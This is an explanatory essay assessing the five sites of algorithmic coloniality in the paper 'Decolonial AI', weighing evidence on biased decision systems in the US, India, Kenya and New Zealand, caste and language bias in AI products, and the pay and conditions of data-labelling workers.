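# The five sites of algorithmic coloniality in "Decolonial AI" by Mohamed, Png and Isaac

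## The paper and what it means by a site of coloniality

Decolonial theory is scholarship about how colonial rule shaped the modern world and what remained of it after the colonies became independent. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac apply that theory to artificial intelligence. They argue that AI continues colonial patterns of power, and they name five places where they see this happening, which they call sites of coloniality: automated decision systems, data labelling, the testing of software on vulnerable populations, AI governance, and AI for international development.

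The journal *Philosophy & Technology* received the paper on 16 January 2020, accepted it on 26 May and published it online on 12 July. The three authors contributed equally. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and Png worked at the University of Oxford. They say that the opinions are their own and not necessarily those of their organisations. The DeepMind affiliation matters a little to the argument, because they count large technology companies among the centres of power that need scrutiny. According to RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021), an article on a knowledge-management site, the paper ranked 87th on a list of the hundred most discussed research publications of 2020 by Altmetric, a company that tracks attention to research.

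Mohamed, Png and Isaac want to use history for foresight, by which they mean anticipating how choices made today shape the future. Research ethics has tended to respond to harm after it happens. The Belmont Report of 1978, which set basic principles for research on human subjects in the United States, followed the exposure of the syphilis study that the US Public Health Service ran on Black men at Tuskegee. AI researchers wrote their own principles at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Mohamed and colleagues complain that these concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, without recognising that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first. The remedies they propose are a technical practice that keeps questioning its own assumptions, exchanges in which the powerful learn from the less powerful, and stronger political communities around AI.

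### Colonialism and what outlasts it

*Decolonial AI* describes historical colonialism as involving the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and human labour, and direct control of social structures. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, give the example of Latin America, where European colonisers imposed forced labour on Indigenous people and reserved wages and high office for whites.

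Coloniality means the patterns of power that colonial rule set up and that persist after it has ended. For example, Kenya became independent of Britain in 1963, but English kept its place in Kenyan schooling, though the writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o argued for decades that it should not. Schools, examinations and employers now keep English there without a colonial governor.

Aníbal Quijano, the Peruvian sociologist who coined the phrase "coloniality of power", argued that this power works through control of four areas of life. Muldoon and Wu list these as the economy (land, labour and natural resources), authority (institutions and armies), gender and sexuality (especially the family), and knowledge and subjectivity (what counts as knowledge and how people come to think of themselves). Race shapes all four, since colonisers presented racial ranks as scientific fact and used them to decide who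 did which work. Mohamed and colleagues adopt Quijano's four areas but do not use them to classify their five sites.

Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, doubts that colonialism ever disappeared and so treats "colonialism" and "coloniality" as names for much the same situation. This simplifies the vocabulary, but it assumes that a present arrangement descends from a past one, which still needs to be shown.

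"Decolonial AI" also borrows the distinction between metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre of power, and its periphery is the places or people subject to it. Dependency theory, a school of development economics, uses this distinction to explain why former colonies often stay poor. The trade in minerals for electronics is an example. Muldoon and Wu report that Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in phones and computers, and that the people nearest to such mines often get the least of the value. Writers on the subject often call the periphery the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, most of them once colonised. Mollema also applies the name to marginalised groups inside rich countries.

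Mohamed and colleagues apply the terms "metropole" and "periphery" to states and also to technology companies, which they describe as metropoles with consumers and civil society at the periphery. Applied to companies, the terms no longer match the division between colonial powers and their colonies, because a Google user in London is as peripheral as one in Lagos.

### Five sites under three headings

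Mohamed, Png and Isaac use "algorithmic coloniality" to mean coloniality in how people build, use and govern algorithms. They build on data colonialism, the earlier idea that companies take personal data much as empires took land and labour. They extend this idea to how algorithms then affect a society's allocation of resources, people's behaviour and existing discrimination.

Mohamed and colleagues define sites of coloniality as "cases that exhibit structural inequalities that can be contextualised historically as colonial continuities". A site must therefore involve an inequality that institutions produce regularly, not just a single wrong, and it must be possible to place that inequality in history as a continuation of colonialism. The words "can be" make the second condition fairly easy to meet, because empire touched most of the world and a historian can place a great many things in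 its history.

"Decolonial AI" groups the sites under three forms of harm. In algorithmic oppression, automated systems unjustly subordinate one social group and privilege another. In algorithmic exploitation, the industries around algorithms unfairly use people, often already marginalised, mainly for those industries' benefit. In algorithmic dispossession, regulatory policy concentrates power, assets or rights in a minority at the expense of the majority.

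| Form of harm | Site | Cases the authors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | 1. Algorithmic decision systems | Predictive policing in Delhi; India's Aadhaar identity system; prediction tools in US criminal justice |
| Exploitation | 2. Ghost workers, who label the data that AI systems learn from | Low-paid labelling in former colonies; labelling by prisoners |
| Exploitation | 3. Beta-testing, the trial of early software on real users | The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya; child-welfare prediction in New Zealand; the data firm Palantir in New Orleans |
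| Dispossession | 4. National policies and AI governance | Ethics guidelines that richer countries mostly shaped; the refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign a 2019 declaration on data flows |
| Dispossession | 5. International social development | "AI for Good" programmes |

The cases do not always fit neatly under their headings. The authors define dispossession as the work of regulatory policy, but one of the cases they list under it is an aid project. New Zealand's child-welfare system appears twice, once as a decision system and once as a beta-test. These problems are minor, but they suggest that the scheme is more useful for collecting cases than for sorting them.

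### The argument and its evidence

"Decolonial AI" argues that any account of power and inequality in AI is incomplete if it fails to recognise colonial continuities. This general argument does not depend on any one site. Who gains and who loses from AI depends heavily on who already holds power, and the present distribution of power came about partly through dispossession, enslavement and extraction under colonial rule. According to the paper, most theories of power in AI leave this history out. Someone using such a theory might see that a system treats one group badly in one country but miss that similar groups fare badly elsewhere for related reasons. The paper also sees a practical benefit in including the history, which lets analysts compare Delhi, Auckland and New Orleans without forcing all three into North American or European ideas of identity and harm.

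This is a good argument for a modest conclusion. Every account leaves something out, and the absence of colonial history from one does not show that adding it would explain much. An engineer who wants a face-recognition system to make fewer errors on dark skin may need better photographs and no history, though someone asking why nobody had already collected those photographs may need a good deal of history.

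Mohamed and colleagues collected no new data. They draw their cases from academic studies, policy reports and newspaper stories, and they give no test for telling a colonial continuity from any other inequality. Under site 1, they list identity systems in former colonies together with a recruitment tool that discriminated against women and airport scanners that flagged transgender travellers. The link between the whole list and colonialism is a general thesis that racial capitalism (the idea that capitalism and racism grew up together), class inequality and patriarchy all have colonial roots. If that thesis is enough for a case to count as a site of coloniality, nearly every inequality of race, class or sex will count.

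Readers have used the scheme this loosely. In *Decolonial AI*, a write-up of a reading group's discussion in March 2024, Woodgate records that members found colonial patterns in soap dispensers that fail to recognise darker skin, the dominance of English in programming, and the large share of American users on the social network Mastodon. The group also saw the breadth of decolonial theory as a weakness, because the theory is hard to narrow down to a specific application. Mohamed, Png and Isaac are not responsible for the group's examples, but their definition does not rule them out.

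"Decolonial AI" also warns against grand historical narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. It cautions that the metropole and periphery model, used carelessly, reduces people's lives to crude pairs such as "West and the rest" or "powerful and oppressed". The electronics trade does not fit such pairs neatly. Muldoon and Wu name Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as places where firms refine and assemble components, yet Taiwan and Korea were themselves Japanese colonies until 1945. To correct for such simplifications, Mohamed and colleagues recommend drawing on economics, psychology, literary criticism and the wider critical study of science. This should make the description of a case richer, but it does not settle whether the case belongs on the list.

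### Other causes, and a doubt about decolonising AI

Someone could accept that the harms are real and still think that something else explains them. Muldoon and Wu set out two accounts that lean this way. Shoshana Zuboff, who studies what she calls surveillance capitalism, describes the business models of companies that depend on personal data as a radical break from earlier capitalism. If she is right, researchers should study a new way of making money. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the theory of data colonialism, do see a continuation of colonialism, but they argue that companies now treat social life everywhere as a free resource. They think that elites in the United States and China benefit most, and that the old division between North and South no longer matters in the same way. On either account, a harm could be serious and widespread without following the divisions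 of the old empires.

Another objection is that colonialism relied on brutal physical violence, while data collection does not. Mollema replies that governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, which resembles colonial policing. This reply is persuasive about police and armies, but less so about low pay or a weak position in trade talks. Even in the best cases, it shows that current practices resemble colonial ones without showing that they descend from them.

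A case can have both immediate and colonial causes, though. Mohamed and colleagues mention a US health-care algorithm that passed over Black patients more often than white ones because it relied on patients' past medical spending. That explains the error without reference to empire, but it doesn't explain why the health system spends less on Black patients who are just as sick. Colonial history may well help explain that. The disagreement is over how much it adds, and comparing countries can help. If companies offered the same work on the same terms in Thailand, which no European power colonised, as in an equally poor former colony, then poverty would be most of the explanation.

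Rachel Adams, a researcher based in South Africa, raises a different doubt in *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?* (2021). For her, decolonising means undoing the legacies of colonialism and the logic of race that came with it. She criticises the field of AI ethics, which she regards as itself a colonial way of reasoning, and she criticises AI for dividing people along racial lines. Here she refers to South Africa's past, when the state used biometric tools to monitor the movements of the native population under colonialism and apartheid. As Mollema reports her argument, the call to decolonise AI has only limited value unless it is revolutionary, because reformers can adopt its language without changing the structure.

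Adams leaves open the possibility that AI can be decolonised. She argues that neither AI practitioners nor their critics have yet asked the question in her title, and she acknowledges, but does not discuss, the Indigenous communities that build their own AI in the name of decolonisation. According to LCFI's *Rachel Adams*, her profile page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, she is writing a book about the imperial forces in AI and what decolonising it would require. BILT's *Decolonising AI*, an essay on a University of Bristol teaching site, is more plainly sceptical. Its writer doubts that using generative AI to open up archives or preserve dying languages, as some propose, is a wholly decolonial aim, because the technology relies on taking other people's intellectual property and on a use of labour and natural resources that hits already marginalised people hardest.

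Adams's criticism of ethics applies to Mohamed and colleagues, since one of their stated hopes is to bring AI into line with "established ethical principles". If those principles are part of the colonial inheritance, better compliance with them would not decolonise anything. Mohamed and colleagues share some of this worry, and elsewhere in the paper they object to universal ethics that merely generalise the dominant view. But Adams criticises the proposed remedy, so someone could agree with her entirely and still accept all five sites as correct descriptions of what is wrong.

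Whether they are correct depends on the cases, and each case raises three questions, though Mohamed and colleagues do not put them in this form. The first is whether the harm has occurred or critics have only predicted it. The second is whether it falls along colonial lines, so that former colonies, or peoples whom settlers and slaveholders subjugated, bear more of it than others in similar circumstances. The third is whether colonial history helps to explain it, which takes more than a resemblance between past and present. Something that colonial rule left behind, such as a law, an institution, a set of records or a gap in wages, should link the two and account for something that poverty, weak regulation and ordinary commercial motives leave unexplained.

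## Discrimination by automated decision systems

Mohamed and colleagues argue that automated decision systems often reproduce human prejudice, though police forces, welfare agencies and employers buy them partly because vendors promise consistent, unprejudiced decisions. Developers build the systems from records of past decisions, and a system that learns from unjust decisions will tend to repeat them. Mohamed and colleagues also argue that cases in different countries are connected, because the inequalities behind them have common roots in colonial history.

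"Decolonial AI" cites uneven evidence. Its five cases from outside the United States are cameras on Singapore's lampposts, a policing system in Delhi, India's Aadhaar identity scheme, Kenya's Huduma Namba scheme, and child-welfare prediction in New Zealand, each with one or two citations. The rest of the evidence is mostly American research from 2016 to 2019, and several of those studies measured how much worse a system treated one group than another.

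### Measured discrimination in the United States

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and "Decolonial AI" co-author William Isaac tested the method behind PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will happen. They gave it police records of drug offences in Oakland, California, and compared its forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey. The estimate showed drug use all over the city, but the program would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white districts. Black residents would have faced this policing at about twice the rate of white residents. The study was a simulation and does not show what any police force did.

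*Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how such an error can grow. Officers patrol where the program sends them, find crime there and record it, which strengthens the program's prediction for the same streets. The report also mentions a partial remedy, which is to give the program only crimes reported by the public and leave out those its own patrols discover. Los Angeles police, who had helped to create PredPol, dropped it in 2020, and the company closed in 2023.

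COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, led to a dispute about fairness. Reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica followed more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Gavaghan and colleagues recount that 42% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 22% of the white defendants who did not. The program's maker replied that a score meant the same thing for everyone: among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses.

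Better programming can't remove that conflict, but history helps explain why the recorded rates differ. The COMPAS questionnaire covers whether a defendant's relatives and friends have been arrested, and American courts have imprisoned Black people at about six times the white rate, partly because the law long punished crack far more severely than powder cocaine. A Black defendant is therefore more likely to know someone with a record, regardless of his own conduct. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that such tools might overestimate the risk posed by minority offenders, but it still let judges use COMPAS, provided they received written warnings about its limits.

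*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. "Decolonial AI" cites the study for systems that fail to detect Black faces, a slightly different fault from the one the study measured. Two of the three companies have since left this market. IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew its sex-guessing feature in 2022.

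Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on collections of tweets that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The bias began with the human labellers, who marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them the tweets' likely dialect.

These results describe particular products and datasets, most of which the industry has since replaced, but the same kind of harm has continued. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent test in which researchers sent similar CVs to recruiting software under different names and found that it strongly disfavoured names associated with Black men.

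A biased program may still be an improvement on the people it advises. Gavaghan and colleagues cite a study of police searches in New York, in which a statistical model could have found almost as many weapons as the officers did while searching far fewer people, and with less bias against Black and Hispanic residents.

The American evidence is strong on the first two questions. The harm occurred, or would have occurred if the systems had been used, and it fell on the descendants of enslaved people.

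### Singapore, India and Kenya

Mohamed and colleagues write, in introducing them, that "digital human rights concerns have been widely-raised" about the cases from outside the United States. A serious concern about rights is not always evidence of discrimination, and the cases differ a good deal in how much such evidence they provide.

In Singapore, the concern is that cameras with face recognition would watch everyone. "Decolonial AI" does not identify a group that would suffer more than others, so it is hard to see the case as oppression in the paper's sense of the word.

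Delhi's CMAPS system maps crime and tries to predict where more of it will occur. Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan (2020) did fieldwork on how the city's police collect their data. They found biases that would carry over into the system, which gives good reason to expect discrimination, but the police had disclosed too little about CMAPS for anyone to measure its effects.

Aadhaar gives each resident of India a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. "Decolonial AI" cites only one source on it, a four-page article from 2015. Critics have focused mostly on privacy and exclusion, since a labourer with worn fingerprints may fail the check and lose a food ration. In 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar for welfare and taxes but stopped private companies from demanding it. British officials in Bengal pioneered fingerprinting as a means of identification, which suggests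 a colonial link. But an independent Indian government built Aadhaar for its own reasons, and the colonial parallel explains little about who loses a ration.

The Kenyan case has a stronger colonial link than the one "Decolonial AI" gives. Huduma Namba was to combine existing identity records in one national register. A group representing Kenya's Nubians, whose ancestors were Sudanese soldiers in British service, was among those who challenged it in court. Kenyan officials have long put Nubians through extra vetting before issuing them identity cards, and a register that requires existing papers could exclude anyone who lacks them. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the scheme to continue only under a proper legal framework. In October 2021 it ruled the rollout unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data. The courts therefore intervened before the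 scheme had excluded people on a large scale. Had it gone ahead, the colonial movement of soldiers to Kenya, and the uncertain citizenship of their descendants, would have helped explain who was excluded.

Aadhaar and Huduma Namba are mainly registers, though "Decolonial AI" lists them under predictive systems that use AI. Their main danger is that a person may have no entry or be unable to prove that an entry is theirs, which is a different problem from a biased forecast.

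### Child-welfare prediction in New Zealand

Mohamed and colleagues list New Zealand as a beta-test and write that its government's deployment of predictive algorithms "initially targeted Māori", the country's Indigenous people, but the record does not support that claim about targeting.

A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland, developed the model. The team's 2012 report, *Vulnerable Children*, proposed calculating a risk score whenever a family with a young child began to receive a main welfare benefit. The score estimated the chance that child-protection officers would confirm abuse or neglect before the child turned five. A child was selected for scoring based on the family's benefit claim, regardless of the family's ethnicity.

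*Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case for public servants, describes the first trial, which used past records of 57,986 children. The team started with 224 variables and kept 132, including the carer's time on unemployment benefit and the criminal records of the carer and partner. The model reached 76% on a standard measure of accuracy. This is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom officers later found to be maltreated has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom they did not. Guessing would give 50%.

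Officials at the Ministry of Social Development then planned a two-year study in which they would score newborns, leave the scores unused and see which children came to harm. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), a notice from a New Zealand research clearinghouse, puts the number at 60,000 children. The plan reached the minister, Anne Tolley, in November 2014. She took it to mean that officials would watch children suffer without helping them, ordered a stop and wrote in the margin, "These are children, not lab rats". The public row followed in July 2015. Tim Dare, a philosopher who had reviewed the model's ethics for the ministry, objected that the children would have received the same services as they would have without the study. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, the ministry did intend this, but the reaction still put an end to the tool in New Zealand.

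The ministry had also begun to test whether scores could help social workers with children who had already been reported, as Vine noted at the time. This was a test at intake, far short of a deployment aimed at Māori. "Decolonial AI" presents New Zealand as an example of testing on a marginalised people, but Gavaghan and colleagues, whose report it cites for this case, state that the minister refused to let the tool be trialled there. They add that Vaithianathan's team developed a related tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which did put it into use.

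A concern about Māori remains after this correction. Before the row, the ministry had commissioned a Māori ethical review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* (2013, updated 2015), by Blank, Cram and colleagues, including Vaithianathan and Dare. It reports that Māori made up 69% of the 3,000 children with the highest scores, but 61% of the children with confirmed maltreatment by age two. The model therefore over-identified Māori somewhat, though most of the imbalance was already in the official findings. The ministry thought that a separate model for Māori could correct the rest, and a 2015 feasibility study, *Predictive Modeling*, found that predictions for Māori children were also good by the standards of such tools.

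Even if the model had been equally accurate for all groups, it could still have harmed Māori disproportionately. About 70% of the children whom the ministry's later model rated as high-risk had no confirmed maltreatment by age five. Professionals would have visited their families more often and so seen more to report. Blank and colleagues call this danger hyper-vigilance and expected it to affect Māori disproportionately, along with any benefit from extra help. They add that the stigma of a high score might last longer for Māori families because they understand contact with child-protection agencies in light of generations of child removal.

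The model bears on the third question because one of its strongest predictors was whether a parent had been in contact with child protection as a child. If officials in an earlier generation watched or removed Māori children too readily, the resulting records would raise the scores of those children's own babies. This is a plausible way for past treatment to affect present scores, and the argument in "Decolonial AI" needs such a mechanism, but the paper does not describe one. Nobody has shown how much of the imbalance it accounts for, and poverty must account for a good part. From 2011 to 2013, about 34% of Māori children lived in poor households, compared with 16% of children of European descent.

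Another, more ordinary explanation is "visibility bias" in the data. Agencies notice abuse more often in families who already deal with them, such as those on benefits, according to Reimagining Social Work, a New Zealand social work website. Māori are over-represented among the poor, and so among the families officials see. The website's writer accepts that poverty raises the risk of abuse, but thinks the official figures probably exaggerate the gap. New Zealand had no representative survey that could show by how much.

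Mohamed and colleagues could have chosen better New Zealand examples. Gavaghan and colleagues describe RoC\*RoI, a formula from the 1990s that estimates the risk of reconviction and imprisonment and has informed sentencing and parole. They also describe a police checklist for young offenders that leaves out ethnicity but asks about family matters closely correlated with it. Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed using the checklist to choose who went to boot camps, which would probably have sent a disproportionate number of Māori there. The government's survey of its algorithms found little if any evidence that agencies had consulted the Māori affected.

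### Colonial history, biased data and caste

Mohamed and colleagues use the concept of racial capitalism to connect these harms to colonial history. In their view, the harms that automated tools reproduce are continuous with "histories of racist expropriation", and addressing them requires tracing how capitalism and racism have changed together. The implied argument is that the descendants of people whom colonisers dispossessed or enslaved inherited less wealth and received more police attention, institutions recorded the results, and programs now learn from those records.

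As with the US health-care algorithm, the two explanations are compatible, since history helps explain why the records in Broward County and Auckland are biased against those particular groups. A developer who knows that history can anticipate where bias is likely before anyone has measured it. The history is less useful for choosing a remedy, because the way to stop PredPol's feedback loop is the same whatever caused the bias.

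India is a harder case for the argument. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, point out that caste discrimination is older than colonial rule, although they accept that colonial surveys, with the help of Brahmins, the highest caste, turned varied local hierarchies into fixed categories for the whole country. They also warn that people who defend caste can present it as an authentic Indian tradition that should be recovered from Western influence, and they say that some in India already use decolonial language this way, for example in law. If so, a developer who replaced the Western assumptions in an Indian system with "Indian values" might make it worse for Dalits, the people whom the caste order treats as untouchable.

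For their own evidence, the researchers asked Google's Gemini in December 2025 for 1,536 images of people with sixteen Indian names, alone and in pairs, doing everyday things such as eating, studying and praying. One woman with an upper-caste name appeared on a clean street with flowers, while a person with a lower-caste name held a broom on a dirty one. In images of shared prayer, the model tended to give the leading role to the person with the higher-caste or ambiguous name. The researchers interpreted the images closely but did not report how often each pattern occurred, and they tested only one model. An image generator also doesn't decide who receives rations or whom the police visit. The study is therefore good evidence that caste stereotypes reach AI systems, but rather weak evidence about the automated decision systems in site 1.

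The historical objection does not depend on the pictures, however. It means that India's past as a colony is not enough to make a bias against Dalits in Delhi's police data colonial. Some of that bias might be colonial, since the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 registered whole communities as born criminals, and police suspicion of them survived its repeal. To show this, someone would have to trace that suspicion into the records that CMAPS uses and separate it from older prejudice. Singh and colleagues want researchers to combine the decolonial approach with an anti-caste one, not abandon it. This seems right, since neither history alone would explain such records.

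Some recent research has looked more directly for colonial patterns in content moderation. Escher and colleagues cite findings that platforms enforce their safety rules less well in low-resource languages, meaning those with little digital text or speech for programs to learn from. They also cite interviews in which Bangladeshi Facebook users said the company's moderation favoured Western norms and unfairly censored minority views. Poor moderation in low-resource languages treats users unequally, but the reason may be commercial, since companies have an obvious incentive to spend most where they earn most. Some languages have little digital material because colonial governments kept them out of schools and print, and others because few people speak them. Comparing how well platforms moderate these two groups would reveal more about the role of colonialism than studying either group alone.

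Escher and colleagues' own study is closer to a real test. Parents in Kyrgyzstan, which Russia ruled in the tsarist and Soviet periods, had told members of the team that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. The researchers had automated users search and browse the site, then paid students in Bishkek, the capital, to identify the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no public program could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

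New users in Bishkek saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones, but the balance shifted away from Kyrgyz when users showed children's interests. Although the team submitted every search in both languages, searches on children's topics returned more Russian and far fewer Kyrgyz videos than searches on adult topics. For words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one. A simulated child user that had watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos was seeing more English and wordless videos than Kyrgyz ones after eight steps of browsing. A simulated adult user with Kyrgyz tastes continued to see mostly Kyrgyz videos.

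Escher and colleagues doubt that a shortage of videos explains this. Two Kyrgyz children's channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours, and the researchers argue that English would dominate if supply were the cause, since it is the most common language of uploads. The second argument is not very strong, because a recommender that follows what people in the region already watch would favour Russian regardless of worldwide supply. The researchers themselves list popularity among the possible causes. But Russian is popular there partly because Soviet schools made it compulsory and careers depended on it. The recommender may well be using an ordinary commercial method that amplifies Russian because of this imperial history.

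The team also tried the audit in Algeria, which France governed for more than a century. They expected YouTube to promote French, but it most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They concluded that they knew too little about local habits to interpret the result, and that audits should begin with a community's own concerns. The result also shows that past colonial rule is not enough to predict which content a platform will favour.

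## Data labelling work and the testing of systems on vulnerable populations

A program that recognises pedestrians must learn from pictures in which people have already marked the pedestrians. People also transcribe recordings, sort offensive posts from harmless ones and check what finished systems produce. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri called this largely unseen paid labour "ghost work" in a 2019 book of that name, and "Decolonial AI" treats it as the second of its five sites of algorithmic coloniality.

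More than 50,000 people labelled the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection that revealed the power of deep learning in 2012, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) in *Where does AI come from?* Some data workers impersonate AI by doing a task that customers believe a program does. Many find work on online platforms that pay by the piece, while others work in the offices of annotation companies. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that platform data workers earn an average of $3.30 an hour, compared with $7.60 for online freelancers such as programmers and designers.

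Mohamed and colleagues accept that data labelling brings income and flexibility, but they also describe it as extracting labour and knowledge at very low pay, with little concern for working conditions. The knowledge is mostly common sense, which workers transfer to a company's product through their labels. They argue that colonial rule left some countries poor and with weak labour laws, and that companies now take advantage of this by moving work there. They cite "the location of many ghost workers in previously colonised geographies" as partial evidence, but don't say how many.

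Their sources, two studies that are not about AI, support the first step better than the second. Lucas Ronconi (2015) compared how strictly countries enforce labour law and attributed weak enforcement partly to European colonisation that aimed to extract wealth. Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego (2012) found that regions of the Americas where colonisers had relied on exploited labour are poorer today than other regions of the same countries.

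The two news reports that "Decolonial AI" cites are about AI, but neither shows a colonial pattern. Karen Hao (2019) described prisoners in Finland who classified Finnish-language text for a start-up that struggled to find Finnish speakers on the usual platforms. Prisoners are in a poor position to refuse work, so the case raises a real worry about exploitation, but not about former colonies. Li Yuan (2018) visited labelling workshops in inland China, one of them in a former cement factory, which sold their work to Chinese technology companies.

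### Who does the work, and for whom

Casilli and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. Between 2018 and 2023 they surveyed and interviewed data workers in four countries.

| Country | Questionnaires | Who the workers were | How they found work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 | Two thirds men; over half had degrees; main income for three quarters | International platforms |
| Brazil | 477 | Almost two thirds women; only income for about a third | International platforms |
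| Madagascar | 296 | Over two thirds men; three quarters had higher education | Small local companies |
| France | 909 | Mostly women; extra income for over two thirds | A platform open only to French residents |

The researchers recruited people through particular platforms and companies, so the figures can't show how many labellers live in former colonies. Such a count would have been useful in 2020, because an older study that they cite found that three quarters of the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the pioneering platform, lived in the United States and 16% in India. The work has since spread much further into poorer countries.

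Madagascar, a French colony until 1960, is the best case for a colonial explanation. Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, and traced the labour behind two French products, a checkout terminal for canteens and a program that detects shoplifters. Malagasy workers labelled data for both. Poverty explains why a French start-up would look abroad, but not why it would choose Madagascar over other poor countries.

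Language and old commercial ties help explain it. About 26% of Madagascar's people speak French, and Tubaro and colleagues found that French companies often look for workers in French-speaking countries with such ties to France. Egypt, where only 3% speak French, has more varied clients in Europe and Asia. Neither of the two French products depends much on language, so a common language probably matters more for giving instructions and managing contracts than for the labelling itself. Buyers of ore have less need of a common language, and Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, reports that Madagascar's raw materials go mainly to Japan and South Korea, while its data work goes to France.

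The Madagascar case passes the test for a colonial explanation fairly well, because colonial rule left behind something that explains the route, though it explains the pay less well. The route is also partly the result of later policy, since Madagascar's governments have tried to attract exporters since the 1990s and foreign investors get favourable terms in a free zone.

Elsewhere the routes match the old empires less closely. Data workers in the Philippines, a former American colony, work largely for American companies, but so do those in Venezuela, a former Spanish colony. Casilli told a Spanish government committee that workers in Kenya and Nigeria, both former British colonies, primarily serve American firms, according to the summary of his testimony in the Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Hearing Report* (2025). He also described a flow of work within China, from poorer cities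 to technology centres such as Shenzhen and Shanghai. European colonialism explains little about this flow, and lower wages in the poorer cities are probably enough to explain it.

Casilli and colleagues conclude that the pattern does not simply reproduce historical imperialism, and that present-day influences matter as much as historical ones. Muldoon and Wu go further and argue that inequality in AI production is inseparable from historical colonialism. They call the result a "colonial supply chain of AI", in which an international division of digital labour moves value from workers in the poorer majority of the world to Western technology companies, while Western ideas of knowledge make the arrangement look neutral.

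The thesis of "Decolonial AI" doesn't require each former colony to work for its former ruler, so it is consistent with Kenyans labelling data for Californians. But this makes it hard to test. If any flow of work from a poor country to a rich Western one counts as colonial, the thesis can't be used to separate the effects of empire from those of poverty. It also doesn't cover China's internal trade in data work or the roughly 260,000 data workers in France, where more than one in five of those surveyed lived below the poverty line. Casilli and colleagues propose more simply that AI producers look for pools of disadvantaged people, whatever the source of the disadvantage, and this generalisation covers all four of the countries they studied.

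### Whether the jobs are worth having

One reply to the charge of exploitation is that people choose these jobs because the alternatives are worse, and there is good evidence for this. Venezuelan data workers earn hard currency, which holds its value while inflation wipes out the value of local wages. In Madagascar, most of the workers studied had better pay and social protection than they could get in the informal economy, and many saw the job as a first step into formal employment.

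The same research also weakens the reply. About half of a Malagasy worker's pay was a bonus tied to performance, so income varied. French clients kept such tight control that few management posts were open to locals, and graduates who hoped for promotion mostly moved sideways, such as from labelling to content moderation. The Expert Committee on Democracy at Work also reports that some workers in Madagascar received sugar, rice and beans instead of money, and that pay in Kenya was as low as $1.34 an hour.

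A job can be better than the alternatives and still be exploitative if the employer uses the worker's lack of options to keep nearly all of the gain. Differences in pay for identical work are some evidence of this. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive, big tech should be held accountable* describes a project that paid Americans $25 and Brazilians $9 to photograph and film their own identity documents. Lower living costs in Brazil justify part of the gap from a worker's point of view, but the images were presumably worth about the same to the buyer.

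A campaign that only drove data labelling work away would leave Venezuelans worse off. Raising minimum standards for pay and working conditions is more promising, but a country that does this alone may lose contracts to a cheaper one, which is an argument for international rules.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding international standard for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch notes that the convention covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi driving and delivery. Platform workers gain rights to organise, to a safe workplace and to clear information about their pay, whether or not they are legally employees. They can also ask for a written explanation when an automated decision damages their access to work, and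 for a review if the decision closes their account or withholds their money.

The protection on pay is weaker. Governments must guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but they need only consider doing so for the self-employed, as De Stefano (2026) explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, still regards this as a step forward, and points out that the facts of the job decide who is an employee, whatever the contract says. But a Venezuelan who does small tasks for dozens of clients may well be self-employed under that test too.

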